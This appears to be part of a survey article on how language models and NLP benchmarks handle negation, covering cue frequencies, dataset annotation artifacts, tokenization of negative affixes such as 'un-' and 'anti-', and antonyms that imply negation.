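| Distinct cues | 167 | 36 | 11 |
| Commonest cue | unable: 10.29%, or 28,700 | not: 41.81%, or 116,600 | rather than: 31.05%, or 86,600 |
| Three commonest together | 24%, or 66,900 | 65%, or 181,300 | 71%, or 198,000 |
| Average for each of the others | 1,300 | 3,000 | 10,100 |
| Rarest cue | uncarved: 0.004%, or 11 | forbid: 0.032%, or 89 | be deprived of: 0.045%, or 125 |

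"Not" appears about 10,000 times as often as "uncarved". A few cues account for many of the examples, while a long list of others have very few each. The affixal type has the longest tail of rare cues and is the most varied, since its three most common cues account for only a quarter of its examples. By contrast, "not" appears in two out of five single-word examples.

Eleven examples of "uncarved" may be enough if the model recognises the prefix as a unit and can apply what it has learned from "unable" and "unhappy", but eleven is very few if it has to learn each word separately.

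The counts describe a sample, and Wikipedia as a whole contains more of most cues. Tan and Blanco found about 310,000 suitable sentences with multi-word cues, the scarcest type, and limited the other two types to the same number. Rezaei and Blanco's 3.2 million sentences suggest that "not", "n't" and "never", counted only on the main verb, were about ten times as common in Wikipedia as all eleven multi-word cues together. This ratio is approximate because the two teams used different snapshots and selection rules.

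The full list of words with negative affixes may also be longer than 167. In *Translational Morphosyntax*, Cohen, Goss and colleagues (2017) found 650 different words with a negative prefix in about 437,000 words of journal articles on mouse genetics. Many are probably technical terms that rarely appear in an encyclopedia. But when Tan and Blanco checked 500 of their samples by hand, only three contained a cue that was missing from their list.

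### Affixes compared with separate words

NegCue has equal numbers of its three types by design, so it cannot show how common affixal negation is in ordinary text. Morante and Daelemans give only one total for all cues in the Conan Doyle corpus, but two other studies counted affixes separately.

In 2022, Hossain and colleagues examined negations in CommonsenseQA and SST-2, a collection of film reviews that also supplied some of NegVerse's examples. Affixes accounted for 11.4 percent of the negations in CommonsenseQA (21 of 184 examples) and 28.1 percent in SST-2 (74 of 263). Both samples were small.

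Cohen and colleagues compared the journal articles with doctors' notes from intensive care. They counted the separate negative words "no", "not", "none", "nothing" and "denies". They also listed every word that began with a possible negative prefix, such as "un-", "in-", "de-" or "anti-", and two annotators decided which of these words were negative.

| Text | Separate negative words | Negative affixes |
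|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6% of negations | 11.4% of negations |
| SST-2 film reviews | 71.9% of negations | 28.1% of negations |
| Doctors' notes | 111 per 10,000 words | about 120 per 10,000 words |
| Journal articles | 31 per 10,000 words | 128 per 10,000 words |

(The 120 for doctors' notes comes from the ratio that Cohen and colleagues report. One of the word totals in their table doesn't fit this ratio and is probably a misprint.)

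In the journal articles, negative prefixes are about four times as common as the five separate words. The comparison favours prefixes, because the five words leave out "never", "without" and "n't", while the prefixes include the "de-" of "dephosphorylate", which reverses a process rather than denying a statement. Even so, the share of affixal negation varies too much, from 11 percent in everyday questions to a majority in scientific writing, to call it rare in general.

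The definition of negation can also change its measured frequency. Tan and Blanco cite a figure of just over 13 percent of sentences in biomedical papers, but it comes from a corpus that leaves most affixes unmarked. If a sentence in a journal article has about 25 words, 128 prefixes per 10,000 words is roughly one for every three sentences. Counting them could more than double the 13 percent.

Cohen and colleagues' lists also show how often words begin with the letters of a negative prefix without containing one. In the journal articles, only about one in five of the distinct words that began with these letters had a negative prefix, as "immature" does but "improved" does not. When every occurrence was counted, the share was only 8 percent, partly because the list includes "a-" and many common English words begin with that letter. In training text like this, the letters of a negative prefix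 appear far more often than they mark an actual negation.

BERT and RoBERTa were both trained partly on Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia figures apply to them fairly directly. Current text-generating models are trained on much larger collections, mainly of web pages, where the proportions may differ.

### Negations that don't affect the answer

Hossain and colleagues call a negation important if removing it changes the right answer. An unimportant negation in a training example teaches a model little. In one SNLI example, the premise is "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" and the hypothesis is "A man is doing things with a baton". The label is entailment whether or not the man is wearing a shirt, so the negation is unimportant.

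In 2020, Hossain and colleagues examined 100 negated pairs from each of three inference benchmarks. The negation was unimportant in 76 percent of the pairs from RTE, 52 percent from MultiNLI and 48 percent from SNLI. The 2022 study found higher shares in some other benchmarks, such as 97.7 percent in QNLI. In WSC, where 26 percent of sentences contain a negation, all the examined negations were unimportant.

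Counting negations therefore overstates how much a model can learn about negation from these datasets. About 8.7 percent of QNLI's sentences contain a negation, but only 2.3 percent of those Hossain and colleagues checked were important. If that share holds for the whole dataset, about one sentence in 500 has a negation that affects the answer.

Overall scores can hide the resulting weakness. After fine-tuning on QNLI, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 0.93 on examples without negation and only slightly less, 0.91, on examples with it. But when the 2022 study separated important negations from unimportant ones, the score was 0.67 for the important ones and 0.92 for the rest. The 0.67 is imprecise because it comes from only about 20 examples, but the score was also lower for important negations on the four other benchmarks that had both kinds.

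In the 2020 study, Hossain and colleagues made new pairs from MultiNLI by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and people labelled the results. Three encoder-only models trained on MultiNLI scored between 83 and 88 percent on its original pairs but only 64 to 67 percent on the new ones. Their training data included plenty of negation, with about 200,000 negated sentences in the dataset, though about half of that negation may have made no difference to the label.

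### Negative words as a clue to the label

A cue can also make the label too predictable. To make SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. A quick way to write a contradiction is to add a negative word. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

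Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured such habits by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The value is 0 if the word and the label are independent. If a third of all examples are contradictions and a word appears only in contradictions, the fraction is 1 divided by 1/3, which is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count before the calculation so that very rare words would not rank highest. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction.

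*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis with "nobody is" or "nobody has" in its inference data had the label "contradiction". According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), entailments with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" made up only 1,521 of 206,175 MultiNLI training examples, or about one in 136.

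To test how much such clues could help a model, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier that saw only the hypothesis. No one can work out whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, yet the classifier chose the correct label for 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 percent. Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), also found that models without the premise did much better than this baseline.

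Negative words explain only part of these scores. None of the five words most strongly linked to contradiction in MultiNLI appeared in more than 7.6 percent of its contradictions. The classifier could also use other clues. "Sleeping" often marked a contradiction in SNLI, because it conflicts with almost any activity in a caption, and "outdoors" often marked an entailment.

Models that see both sentences seem to use the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test examples into those the simple classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. Some of the second group may just be harder, but another experiment tested negative words directly. Hossain and colleagues (2020) report that when Wallace and colleagues (2019) attached negation cues to SNLI hypotheses, accuracy fell almost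 to zero on examples whose correct label was entailment or neutral.

The datasets need to include "nobody" in entailment and neutral pairs as well as in contradictions. Adding another 10,000 hypotheses like "Nobody is in a pool", all labelled "contradiction", would make it more reliable for a model to predict "contradiction" from the word "nobody" alone. This problem concerns models that developers fine-tune on such datasets, since ordinary pre-training text has no inference labels.

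Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing words such as "no" across the labels rather than deleting the easy examples. They point out that if researchers removed every contradiction with "no", the word would appear mostly in entailments and neutral pairs and become a clue to those labels instead.

Datasets can also be built without asking people to write contradictions. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes a method that turns a question and a proposed answer into a hypothesis. The hypothesis is entailed only if the answer is correct, so nobody has to add a "not" to make it false. In a sample built from questions about films, negative words were no longer among the strongest signs that a hypothesis did not follow.

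## Negative prefixes and suffixes

A model may miss the prefix in a rare word such as "uncarved" if the tokenizer, which splits the word before the model processes it, puts the break in the wrong place. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) measured how often tokenizers keep a negative affix intact and whether a bad split harms a model's understanding of the word. The most capable model they tested was GPT-4, from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but later experiments help to explain them.

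### How a tokenizer splits "anticlinal"

In geology, "anticlinal" describes rock layers that slope away from a crest in opposite directions. The word is too rare to have its own token in any of the models that Truong and colleagues compared.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which works as follows:

1. The program starts with single characters or bytes as its tokens.
2. In a large sample of text, it finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and merges the pair into a new token.
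3. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, at about 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 100,000 for GPT-4.
4. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the same merges in the order in which it learned them.

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into "ant + ic + l + inal". It merges the first "i" with the "c" after it, so the "i" can't complete "anti". GPT-4's tokenizer produces "antic + l + inal", perhaps because common words such as "anticipate" also begin with "antic". BERT uses a related method, WordPiece, which chooses the merges that most increase the probability of the sample text. It produces "anti + clin + al", which keeps the prefix intact. Both methods rely only on statistics, so tokens match prefixes only by chance.

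Truong and colleagues sort the results by a rule that they call NegMorph:

- **Correct:** the negative affix is a token of its own, as in "anti + clin + al".
- **Under-segmented:** the affix is inside a longer token, as in "antic + l + inal".
- **Over-segmented:** no single token contains the whole affix, as in "ant + ic + l + inal".

The rule ignores how the rest of the word is split, so it would accept "un + pl + uv + ial" even though "pluvial" (rainy) is broken into fragments. It also counts a word as under-segmented if the whole word is one token. If "impossible" has its own token, for example, NegMorph treats this as a mistake because the prefix "im-" is inside a longer token.

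| Model | Tokens for "anticlinal" | Negative affixes kept intact, all words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | anti + clin + al | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa, GPT-2 | antic + l + inal | 61.4% |
| Llama 2 | ant + ic + l + inal | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 | antic + l + inal | 67.1% |
| XLNet | anti + clin + al | 70.7% |
| ALBERT | anti + clin + al | 73.7% |
| Flan-T5 | anti + clin + al | 75.1% |

The best tokenizer kept only about three quarters of the affixes intact. BERT's tokenizer handled "anticlinal" correctly but had the lowest score overall. XLNet and ALBERT build their vocabularies by starting with a large set of tokens and removing some until it reaches the target size. Their tokenizers preserved more affixes than most of those that use BPE.

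Most of the mistakes were under-segmentation. Tokenizers often split "ill" off "illogical", "irre" off "irregular" and "as" off "asymmetric". "Ill" could be especially misleading because it is a word with its own meaning.

### Recognising a negated word

The words came from a dictionary that Chantal van Son, Emiel van Miltenburg and Roser Morante published in 2016. It contains 2,089 affixal negations, such as "unintended", and their 2,055 non-negated opposites, such as "intended". The numbers differ because some words have more than one opposite, such as "intrusive", which has both "unintrusive" and "extrusive". Tan and Blanco later used the same dictionary to identify the affixal cues in NegCue.

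Truong and colleagues asked models whether each word contained a negation. They first fine-tuned five smaller models on 80 percent of the words and tested them on the rest. All five scored between 93 and 95 percent. BERT did best, at 94.9 percent, even though its tokenizer had preserved the fewest affixes.

They then tested three larger models with prompts only. The few-shot prompt defined negation and gave two worked examples: "decentralize" contains a negation because it adds the negative prefix "de-" to "centralize", while "deserve" only happens to begin with the same letters. The table gives accuracy on the negated words.

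| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot, with a hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 70.7% | 76.7% | 95.6% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 86.7% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

GPT-4 scored over 99 percent on words without negation with either prompt, so almost all its mistakes were negated words that it did not classify as negated. The few-shot prompt raised its score on negated words by almost 11 points without changing the network or the tokenizer, so part of the problem must have been that the zero-shot prompt did not define "negation".

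### Why a hyphen helps

The last column of the table shows results after Truong and colleagues separated the affix with a hyphen, as in "un-intended". The published word list, *affixal negation*, also includes "in-adequacy" and "dis-prove". The hyphen made tokenizers far more likely to keep the affix intact, and all three models became more accurate.

With ordinary spelling, however, Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splitting and accuracy on the negated words, though their introduction mentions a weak positive one. The two findings are compatible because the hyphen test compares two spellings of the same word, while the correlation compares different words, which also differ in how well the model has learned them. A common word is more likely to be a single token, which NegMorph counts as a mistake, but it appears often in the training data,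 so the model has probably learned its meaning. A rarer word may be split correctly and still be poorly learned. Correct splitting could therefore improve accuracy without producing a significant correlation across words.

The hyphen not only protects the affix but also marks the boundary between the parts of the word, and the question was about those parts. For GPT-4, the share of intact affixes rose by 26 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.6 points over the few-shot result with normal spelling. For Llama 2, the increases were 33 and 19 points. The larger gain of 13.3 points that the paper gives for GPT-4 is relative to the zero-shot prompt, so it includes the effect of the definition and examples. *UNVEILING* (2025), a study of puzzles from linguistics olympiads, similarly reports that marking the boundaries between the parts of words raised the scores of the better models.

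The hyphen test has no control with words such as "de-serve", so a model might have treated any hyphenated prefix as a negation. Another test in the study makes this unlikely, because the models hardly ever reported a negation when the researchers attached non-negative prefixes to invented words, as in "auto-roagly".

### How a network reassembles a word

A model can process a badly split word correctly because the network recombines the pieces in its early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) traced this process across layers, and Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified the components responsible. They took English words that Llama 2 normally represents as one token, split each in two, and compared the network's internal representations of the split and whole versions.

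Splitting a word at a grammatical boundary did not always work better. With "ad + vanced", the model predicted much the same next words as for "advanced", such as "technology". With the grammatical split, "advance + d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. NegMorph evaluates splits by grammar, but grammatical pieces may not be the ones the network can recombine.

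To find where the recombination happens, Busigin and Pinter copied internal values from a split that worked into one that failed. For example, "po + or" worked but "err + or" did not. Both end in the same token, so any difference has to come from the first one. Copying the output of a single early attention layer, which passes information between tokens, closed 53 percent of the gap on average. In effect, this output carries information from the first token about which word the last token belongs to, and the next component combines it with the last token.

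Twelve models from eight families all showed the same two steps in the first third of their layers. The experiment covers only words that also exist as single tokens, so it shows how a model recovers a word it has already learned. It has no learned word to recover for a new one such as "unlightfast".

Tolerance of unusual splits develops during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared the model OLMo 2 at different stages of training and found that different splits of the same text came to have more similar representations, except in the last layer. The representations never became identical. Unusual splits harm some models' answers more than others. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that random splits lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 points for Qwen 2.5, 11.6 for Llama 3.1 and 16.3 for OLMo 2. *Language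 Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also finds large differences between languages and tasks.

### GPT-4's 235 errors

Truong and colleagues sorted the errors that GPT-4 made with the few-shot prompt. The numbers in the table are calculated from their percentages. The last column is not from the paper.

| Type | Examples | Errors | Did GPT-4 misunderstand? |
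|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of action | divest, diverge, detach | 50 | a dispute over the definition |
| Reversal of direction | outdoors, descending, downstairs | 48 | a dispute over the definition |
| Ordinary negation | illicit, immortal, informality | 40 | yes |
| Insufficiency | hypoglycemia, inferior, underpay | 31 | a dispute over the definition |
| Mistakes in the dictionary | uncle, intense, increment | 25 | no |
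| Positive words | fearless, indispensable, unselfishly | 19 | yes |
| Wrongness | infamy, malignant, misconstruction | 11 | a dispute over the definition |
| Rare words | asyndetic, abactinal, syncategorem | 11 | in some cases |

The dictionary lists "uncle" as a negation, but GPT-4 correctly did not count it as one. GPT-4's rejection of "downstairs" and "underpay" was also defensible, since both are indirect negations, which the dictionary includes but many people would not.

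The words that reverse an action are less clear, because the prompt had presented "decentralize", which also reverses an action, as a negation. But its explanation of the word was "centralize" plus "de-", which doesn't fit "detach" because English has no verb "tach".

Disputed definitions account for 140 of GPT-4's errors on the negated words, and mistakes in the dictionary account for another 25. Together these make up 70 percent of the errors. If all 165 answers counted as correct, GPT-4's accuracy on these words would be about 97 percent instead of 89.

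Most of the other 70 errors are real failures, since "immortal" means "not mortal" and a fearless person is one without fear. Truong and colleagues think that models confuse negation with negative sentiment because they have had too much exposure to sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. If they are right, GPT-4 had seen negation and unfavourable opinions together so often that it failed to recognise a negation in a compliment. Its training would have lacked varied contexts rather than examples of "-less".

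Only some of the rare words are ordinary negations. "Asyndetic" is one, since it means "without conjunctions". "Abactinal" describes a position, the side of a starfish facing away from its mouth.

### Invented words and false alarms

A model could answer correctly about "unhappy" by recognising the prefix or by remembering the whole word. To separate the two, Truong and colleagues attached 40 negative affixes and 40 other affixes to 11 invented words, such as "roagly", "vibble" and "drok". This gave 880 words, including "dis-roagly" and "auto-roagly". The tokenizers kept the negative affixes intact, so the models' errors did not come from splitting them badly.

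| Model | Negative affixes | Other affixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 57.5% | 99.1% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 62.7% | 96.4% |

GPT-4 accepted fewer than half of the invented negations. Most errors, however, involved affixes that are negative only in certain words, such as "a-", "di-", "ef-", "para-" and "re-". A reader would probably take "re-roagly" to mean "roagly again". The test also gives each affix the same weight, while a dictionary has many more words with "un-" than with "ef-". The low score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 failed to apply "un-" to new words. Some of the combinations are also odd as English, since "roagly" looks like an adjective and "-less" normally attaches to nouns.

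Truong and colleagues conclude that a model needs knowledge of the word to tell whether an affix is negative. People need this knowledge too, since no rule about the letters "de" will separate "decentralize" from "deserve".

The false-alarm test covered 330 real words that have no negated meaning but whose first or last token looks like a negative affix. The researchers chose the words with Flan-T5's tokenizer and tested only that model. The model answered correctly for 95.8 percent of them, so it must have used more than the token that resembled an affix. Most of the 14 or so errors were on words beginning with "uni-", such as "unidirectional" and "univalent", which the tokenizer had split after "un". The bad split probably caused these errors.

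The models seem to combine evidence from the affix with what they have learned about the word, and the affix is a less certain cue for words they have learned less about. A model that treated every "un" token as a negation would have failed on far more of the 330 words, and one that relied only on memorized words would have had no basis for accepting any of the invented negations.

### Sentiment

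In everyday use, a model has to respond to a negated word more often than it has to classify one, so Truong and colleagues also tested sentiment analysis. When the three models judged single words with negative affixes, they recognised nearly all the words with negative sentiment but had trouble with the others. Flan-T5 and Llama 2 often labelled neutral words negative, while GPT-4 tended to label positive words neutral.

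In one dataset of whole sentences from film reviews, the models did about as well on sentences with affixal negation as on those without it. In another, they did better on the sentences with affixal negation. They were more accurate on unfavourable reviews with a negative affix than on favourable ones.

Truong and colleagues then replaced each affix with "not", so that "uninteresting" became "not interesting". Accuracy fell slightly in both datasets, and they infer that an affix is a stronger cue to sentiment than "not". They assume that the replacement hardly changes the meaning, but "uninteresting" is a contrary of "interesting" and often expresses a harsher judgement than "not interesting". The models may have responded to the milder wording. The replacement can also produce awkward English, since "an uninteresting film" becomes "an not interesting film".

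These results show that the models can use negative affixes, but they are weak evidence that a model understands negation. A model could learn that "uninteresting" is an insult without connecting it to "interesting".

### Rules or remembered words?

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a model applies rules to parts of words. They used the suffixes "-ity" and "-ness", which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" usually take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two.

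Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model whose training text is public, 50 invented adjectives for each of these four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". They compared its choices with those of two simple programs trained on words from the same text. One program derives rules, while the other works by analogy, storing all the words and choosing by similarity to them. For "pepulative", for example, the rule program chose "pepulativity" because most similar adjectives take "-ity". GPT-J chose "pepulativeness", as did the analogy program when it counted every occurrence of a word, because "manipulativeness" is so common in the training text.

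For the regular endings, the two programs matched GPT-J about equally well. For "-ous", the analogy program matched 70 percent of GPT-J's choices and the best version of the rule program matched 66 percent. For "-ive", the figures were 69 and 66 percent, too close to favour either account.

Word frequency provides better evidence of whether GPT-J forms nouns like "fearlessness" by a rule. If it did, it should be equally confident about rare and common nouns of this kind. But it was more confident about the common ones for all ten endings in the study, including "-less", which takes "-ness" almost without exception. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J stores the individual words and generalises from them.

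GPT-J also gives more weight to words that occur often, whereas people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern. If negative prefixes work the same way, a few common words such as "unable" could affect how a model treats a new word beginning with "un-" more than many rare words do. Adding rare words to the training data would then help less than you would expect from their number.

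People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know "pre-" and "cancellation". Hofmann and colleagues compared 1,005 rare words that have such recognisable parts with 1,830 that don't. People rated the words with recognisable parts as more familiar, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. GPT-4 chose the suffix people preferred for only 44 percent of the invented "-ive" adjectives and 40 percent of those in "-ous", compared with 63 and 50 percent for GPT-J.

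### Why new prefixes are harder to write than new suffixes

Most tokenizers mark the start of a word so that a program can later put the spaces back, so the token for "tiktok" at the start of a word is different from the token for "tiktok" inside a word. *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) uses this difference to explain why models have more trouble with new prefixes than with new suffixes. "Tiktoker" can begin with the same token as "tiktok", but "untiktok" cannot contain that token, because "tiktok" no longer starts the word. The model has to learn separately that both tokens represent the same word.

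Lerner and Yvon asked models to produce a word from its definition. For "not lightfast", the answer is "unlightfast", and for "in a lightfast manner", it is "lightfastly". Each prompt included five worked examples, which either mixed prefixes and suffixes or all matched the type being tested, depending on the condition. The table shows the share of exact answers for real English adjectives.

| Model | "un-", mixed examples | "-ly", mixed examples | "un-", matching examples | "-ly", matching examples |
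|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (560M) | 10.5% | 47.7% | 56.1% | 77.1% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 48.8% | 72.4% | 89.3% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 71.5% | 81.2% | 94.9% | 87.9% |

With mixed examples, every model did worse on "un-". Matching examples removed the disadvantage for the two larger models, which suggests that they could write the prefix but that the mixed examples did not always make it clear that the task required it.

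In a third condition, Lerner and Yvon put a space after the prefix, so that "pluvial" had the same tokens in "un pluvial" as on its own. All three models, including the smallest, then scored at least 99 percent on "un-". This shows how much the tokens matter, but the task was also easier, because the model only had to write "un" and copy the adjective.

More training data can partly make up for the split. Lerner and Yvon took pairs of tokens with the same letters, one used at the start of a word and one used inside it, and measured how often the network's representation of the first was closest to that of the second. In CroissantLLM, a bilingual French and English model, this share rose from 55 percent of pairs after 300 billion tokens of training to 72 percent after 3 trillion. Training coverage and tokenization are therefore not independent explanations, because a model needs more text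 to learn a connection that tokenization obscures.

### Newer models and other languages

Since 2024, researchers have tested newer models on many kinds of word formation, but mostly not on English negative affixes. The results for invented words differ widely. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested adjectives modelled on "asleep", which English speakers don't put before a noun and whose "a-" is not negative. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 19 of 20 invented examples and all 20 ordinary invented adjectives. Temesgen, Di Marco and Fraser (2025), in *Extracting Linguistic Information from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to divide words into their parts and found little evidence that either had learned abstract rules.

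Models make even less use of vague hints in a word's form. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two invented Italian words was closer in meaning to a real one, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism). GPT-4o, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models agreed with Italian speakers between 48 and 56 percent of the time, no better than chance. An older program that compares short sequences of letters reached 66 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization and training coverage as possible causes. When the choice was between two real words, the best of these models reached almost 60 percent, slightly above the older program.

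Frequency still matters for recent models. In *YallaMorph* (2026), a test of Arabic word forms, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell steadily as the forms became rarer. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026), also about Arabic, finds that some models handle invented words as well as real ones, while others do much worse on them. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested plurals of invented words in four languages and found that the number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of the grammar did. This fits the coverage explanation, since larger communities usually produce more text.

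The case for grammatically correct tokens has weakened. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) reports a very small negative correlation between splitting words correctly and model performance. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) examines Tagalog, which inserts some affixes inside words, so that "sulat" (write) becomes "sumulat" (wrote). Tokenizers that recovered the root helped the model, even when they did not recover it in a linguistically correct way.

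Averages can hide a benefit for unfamiliar words, though. In *Preserving Morphemes* (2026), grammatical splits helped small models of Nepali mainly in recognising names absent from their training data. By analogy, a better split might help with "uncarved" even if it does nothing for "unhappy".

The position of a negative affix can matter. Turkish negates a verb with a suffix in the middle of the word, while Czech and Persian use a prefix. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words that, like English "ever", occur mainly in negative sentences. Small models trained on a single language scored 62.7 percent for Turkish, 74.5 for Czech and 89.3 for Persian. The Turkish suffix "-ma-" looks the same as one that turns a verb into a noun, and the tokenizer gives "duymadı" (did not hear) and "duymayı" (hearing, as an object) the same first token, "duyma". The paper offers this overlap as a hypothesis for the low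 Turkish score and describes the grammar as an unlikely cause, because the Turkish pattern is very regular.

In English, current models can handle a negative prefix better than a separate "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that 25 of 29 models answered questions more accurately with "incorrect" or "invalid" than with "not correct" or "not valid".

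## Antonyms and other words that imply negation

A sentence can rule something out without containing "not", a negative prefix or any other negative word. For example, "The soup is cold" implies that the soup is not hot. The reverse is not true, because soup that is not hot may be lukewarm, so "cold" is an antonym of "hot" but not its negation.

Some antonyms do work as negations. So and colleagues distinguish three kinds of antonym and accept only complementary ones as a way of negating a sentence. The last two columns of the table are not from their paper.

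| Kind | Examples | Can both be false? | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | alive/dead, occupied/vacant | no | no |
| Gradable | hot/cold, tall/short | yes | no |
| Relational | teacher/student, parent/child | yes | yes |

So and colleagues class relational antonyms as contradictions, which is sometimes too strong, since someone who teaches by day and takes evening classes is both a teacher and a student. Complementary antonyms are not always exact negations either. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), a paper on turning formal mathematics into ordinary language, gives "even" and "odd" as an example of predicates defined as negations of each other. This is right for whole numbers, but 2.5 is neither even nor odd.

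"Loyal" and "disloyal" are gradable. Suppose a party has three members. Ada supports it, Ben no longer cares about it, and Cleo works against it.

| Description | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| loyal | true | false | false |
| not loyal | false | true | true |
| disloyal | false | false | true |
| indifferent | false | true | false |
| not disloyal | true | true | false |

Only "not loyal" has the opposite value to "loyal" in every column. If a model rewrites "Ben is not loyal" as "Ben is disloyal", it adds the claim that he opposes the party.

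### Double negatives such as "not unhappy"

Like "not unhappy", "not disloyal" leaves room for a neutral case, since it is true of Ben as well as Ada.

So and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use double negatives as paraphrases. One paraphrase described a man who "was honoured" to meet world dignitaries as "not unhappy" to meet them, which sounds almost grudging. Another replaced "fuses" with "does not fail to fuse". A style that does not fail to fuse samba and funk does fuse them, but the new wording adds emphasis. They left double negatives out of their test.

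A negated adjective can also have several positive interpretations. Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, give both "I am just ok" and "I am happy" as interpretations of "I am not sad". We can tell which one the speaker means only from context.

Sentiment analysis programs, which classify text as favourable or unfavourable, can mistakenly treat two negatives as doubly negative. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) describes earlier work in which sentiment analysis classified "he is not too bad" as unfavourable.

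### Verbs and nouns with a negative meaning

Some verbs and nouns are negative by themselves. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) includes "refuse", "deny", "lack" and "fail" in this group and treats antonyms separately. "Refuse" has a negative meaning whatever statement it is compared with, while "slow" is not a negative word and conflicts only with statements that imply "fast".

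These words differ in what they deny:

- "The team lacked experience" means that the team had no experience, or not enough.
- "The absence of smoke reassured her" presents it as a fact that there was no smoke.
- "She failed to open the door" means that she did not open it, and suggests that she tried.
- "He denied taking the money" means that he said he had not taken it. He may have taken it all the same.
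- "The rules forbid smoking" means that the rules require people not to smoke. Some people may smoke anyway.

A program therefore cannot simply replace each of these words with "not". Changing "She failed to open the door" to "She did not open the door" keeps most of the meaning, but changing "He denied taking the money" to "He did not take the money" presents his denial as fact. The words also differ when they are themselves negated. "She did not fail to open the door" means that she opened it, while "He did not deny taking the money" does not establish that he took it.

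*From No to Know* (2025) points out that models have to recognise antonyms and other words that imply negation from their meaning, because there is no separate negative marker.

### Why opposites look alike to a model

Models probably confuse "hot" and "cold" because of how they learn what words mean. A shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, since both words are common.

Language models rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words found in similar contexts have related meanings. This works well for "tiny" and "little", but opposites also share contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the adjective.

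Older programs such as GloVe gave each word one vector, a fixed list of numbers that reflects the words found near it in the training text. Researchers usually compare two vectors u and v by their cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Suppose "hot" appears 10 times near "water", 8 times near "weather" and 6 times near "coffee", and the counts for "cold" are 9, 10 and 4. The cosine is then 194 / (√200 × √197), or about 0.98, so the vectors for these two opposites point in almost the same direction.

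The same thing happens with real vectors. According to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019), the words closest to "small" in GloVe include "tiny" and "little" but also "large" and "big". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) reports that such models return both "conventional" and "informal" as words related to "formal". Its improved vectors separated antonyms from synonyms with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. Counter-fitting, another method from 2016, adjusts trained vectors to move antonyms apart and synonyms closer together, but it needs a list of both.

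Two word vectors can be close overall and still differ in a consistent way. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) found that ordinary word vectors already contain enough information to separate antonyms from synonyms. Cosine similarity doesn't show this difference because it reduces the comparison to one number.

### What contextual models changed

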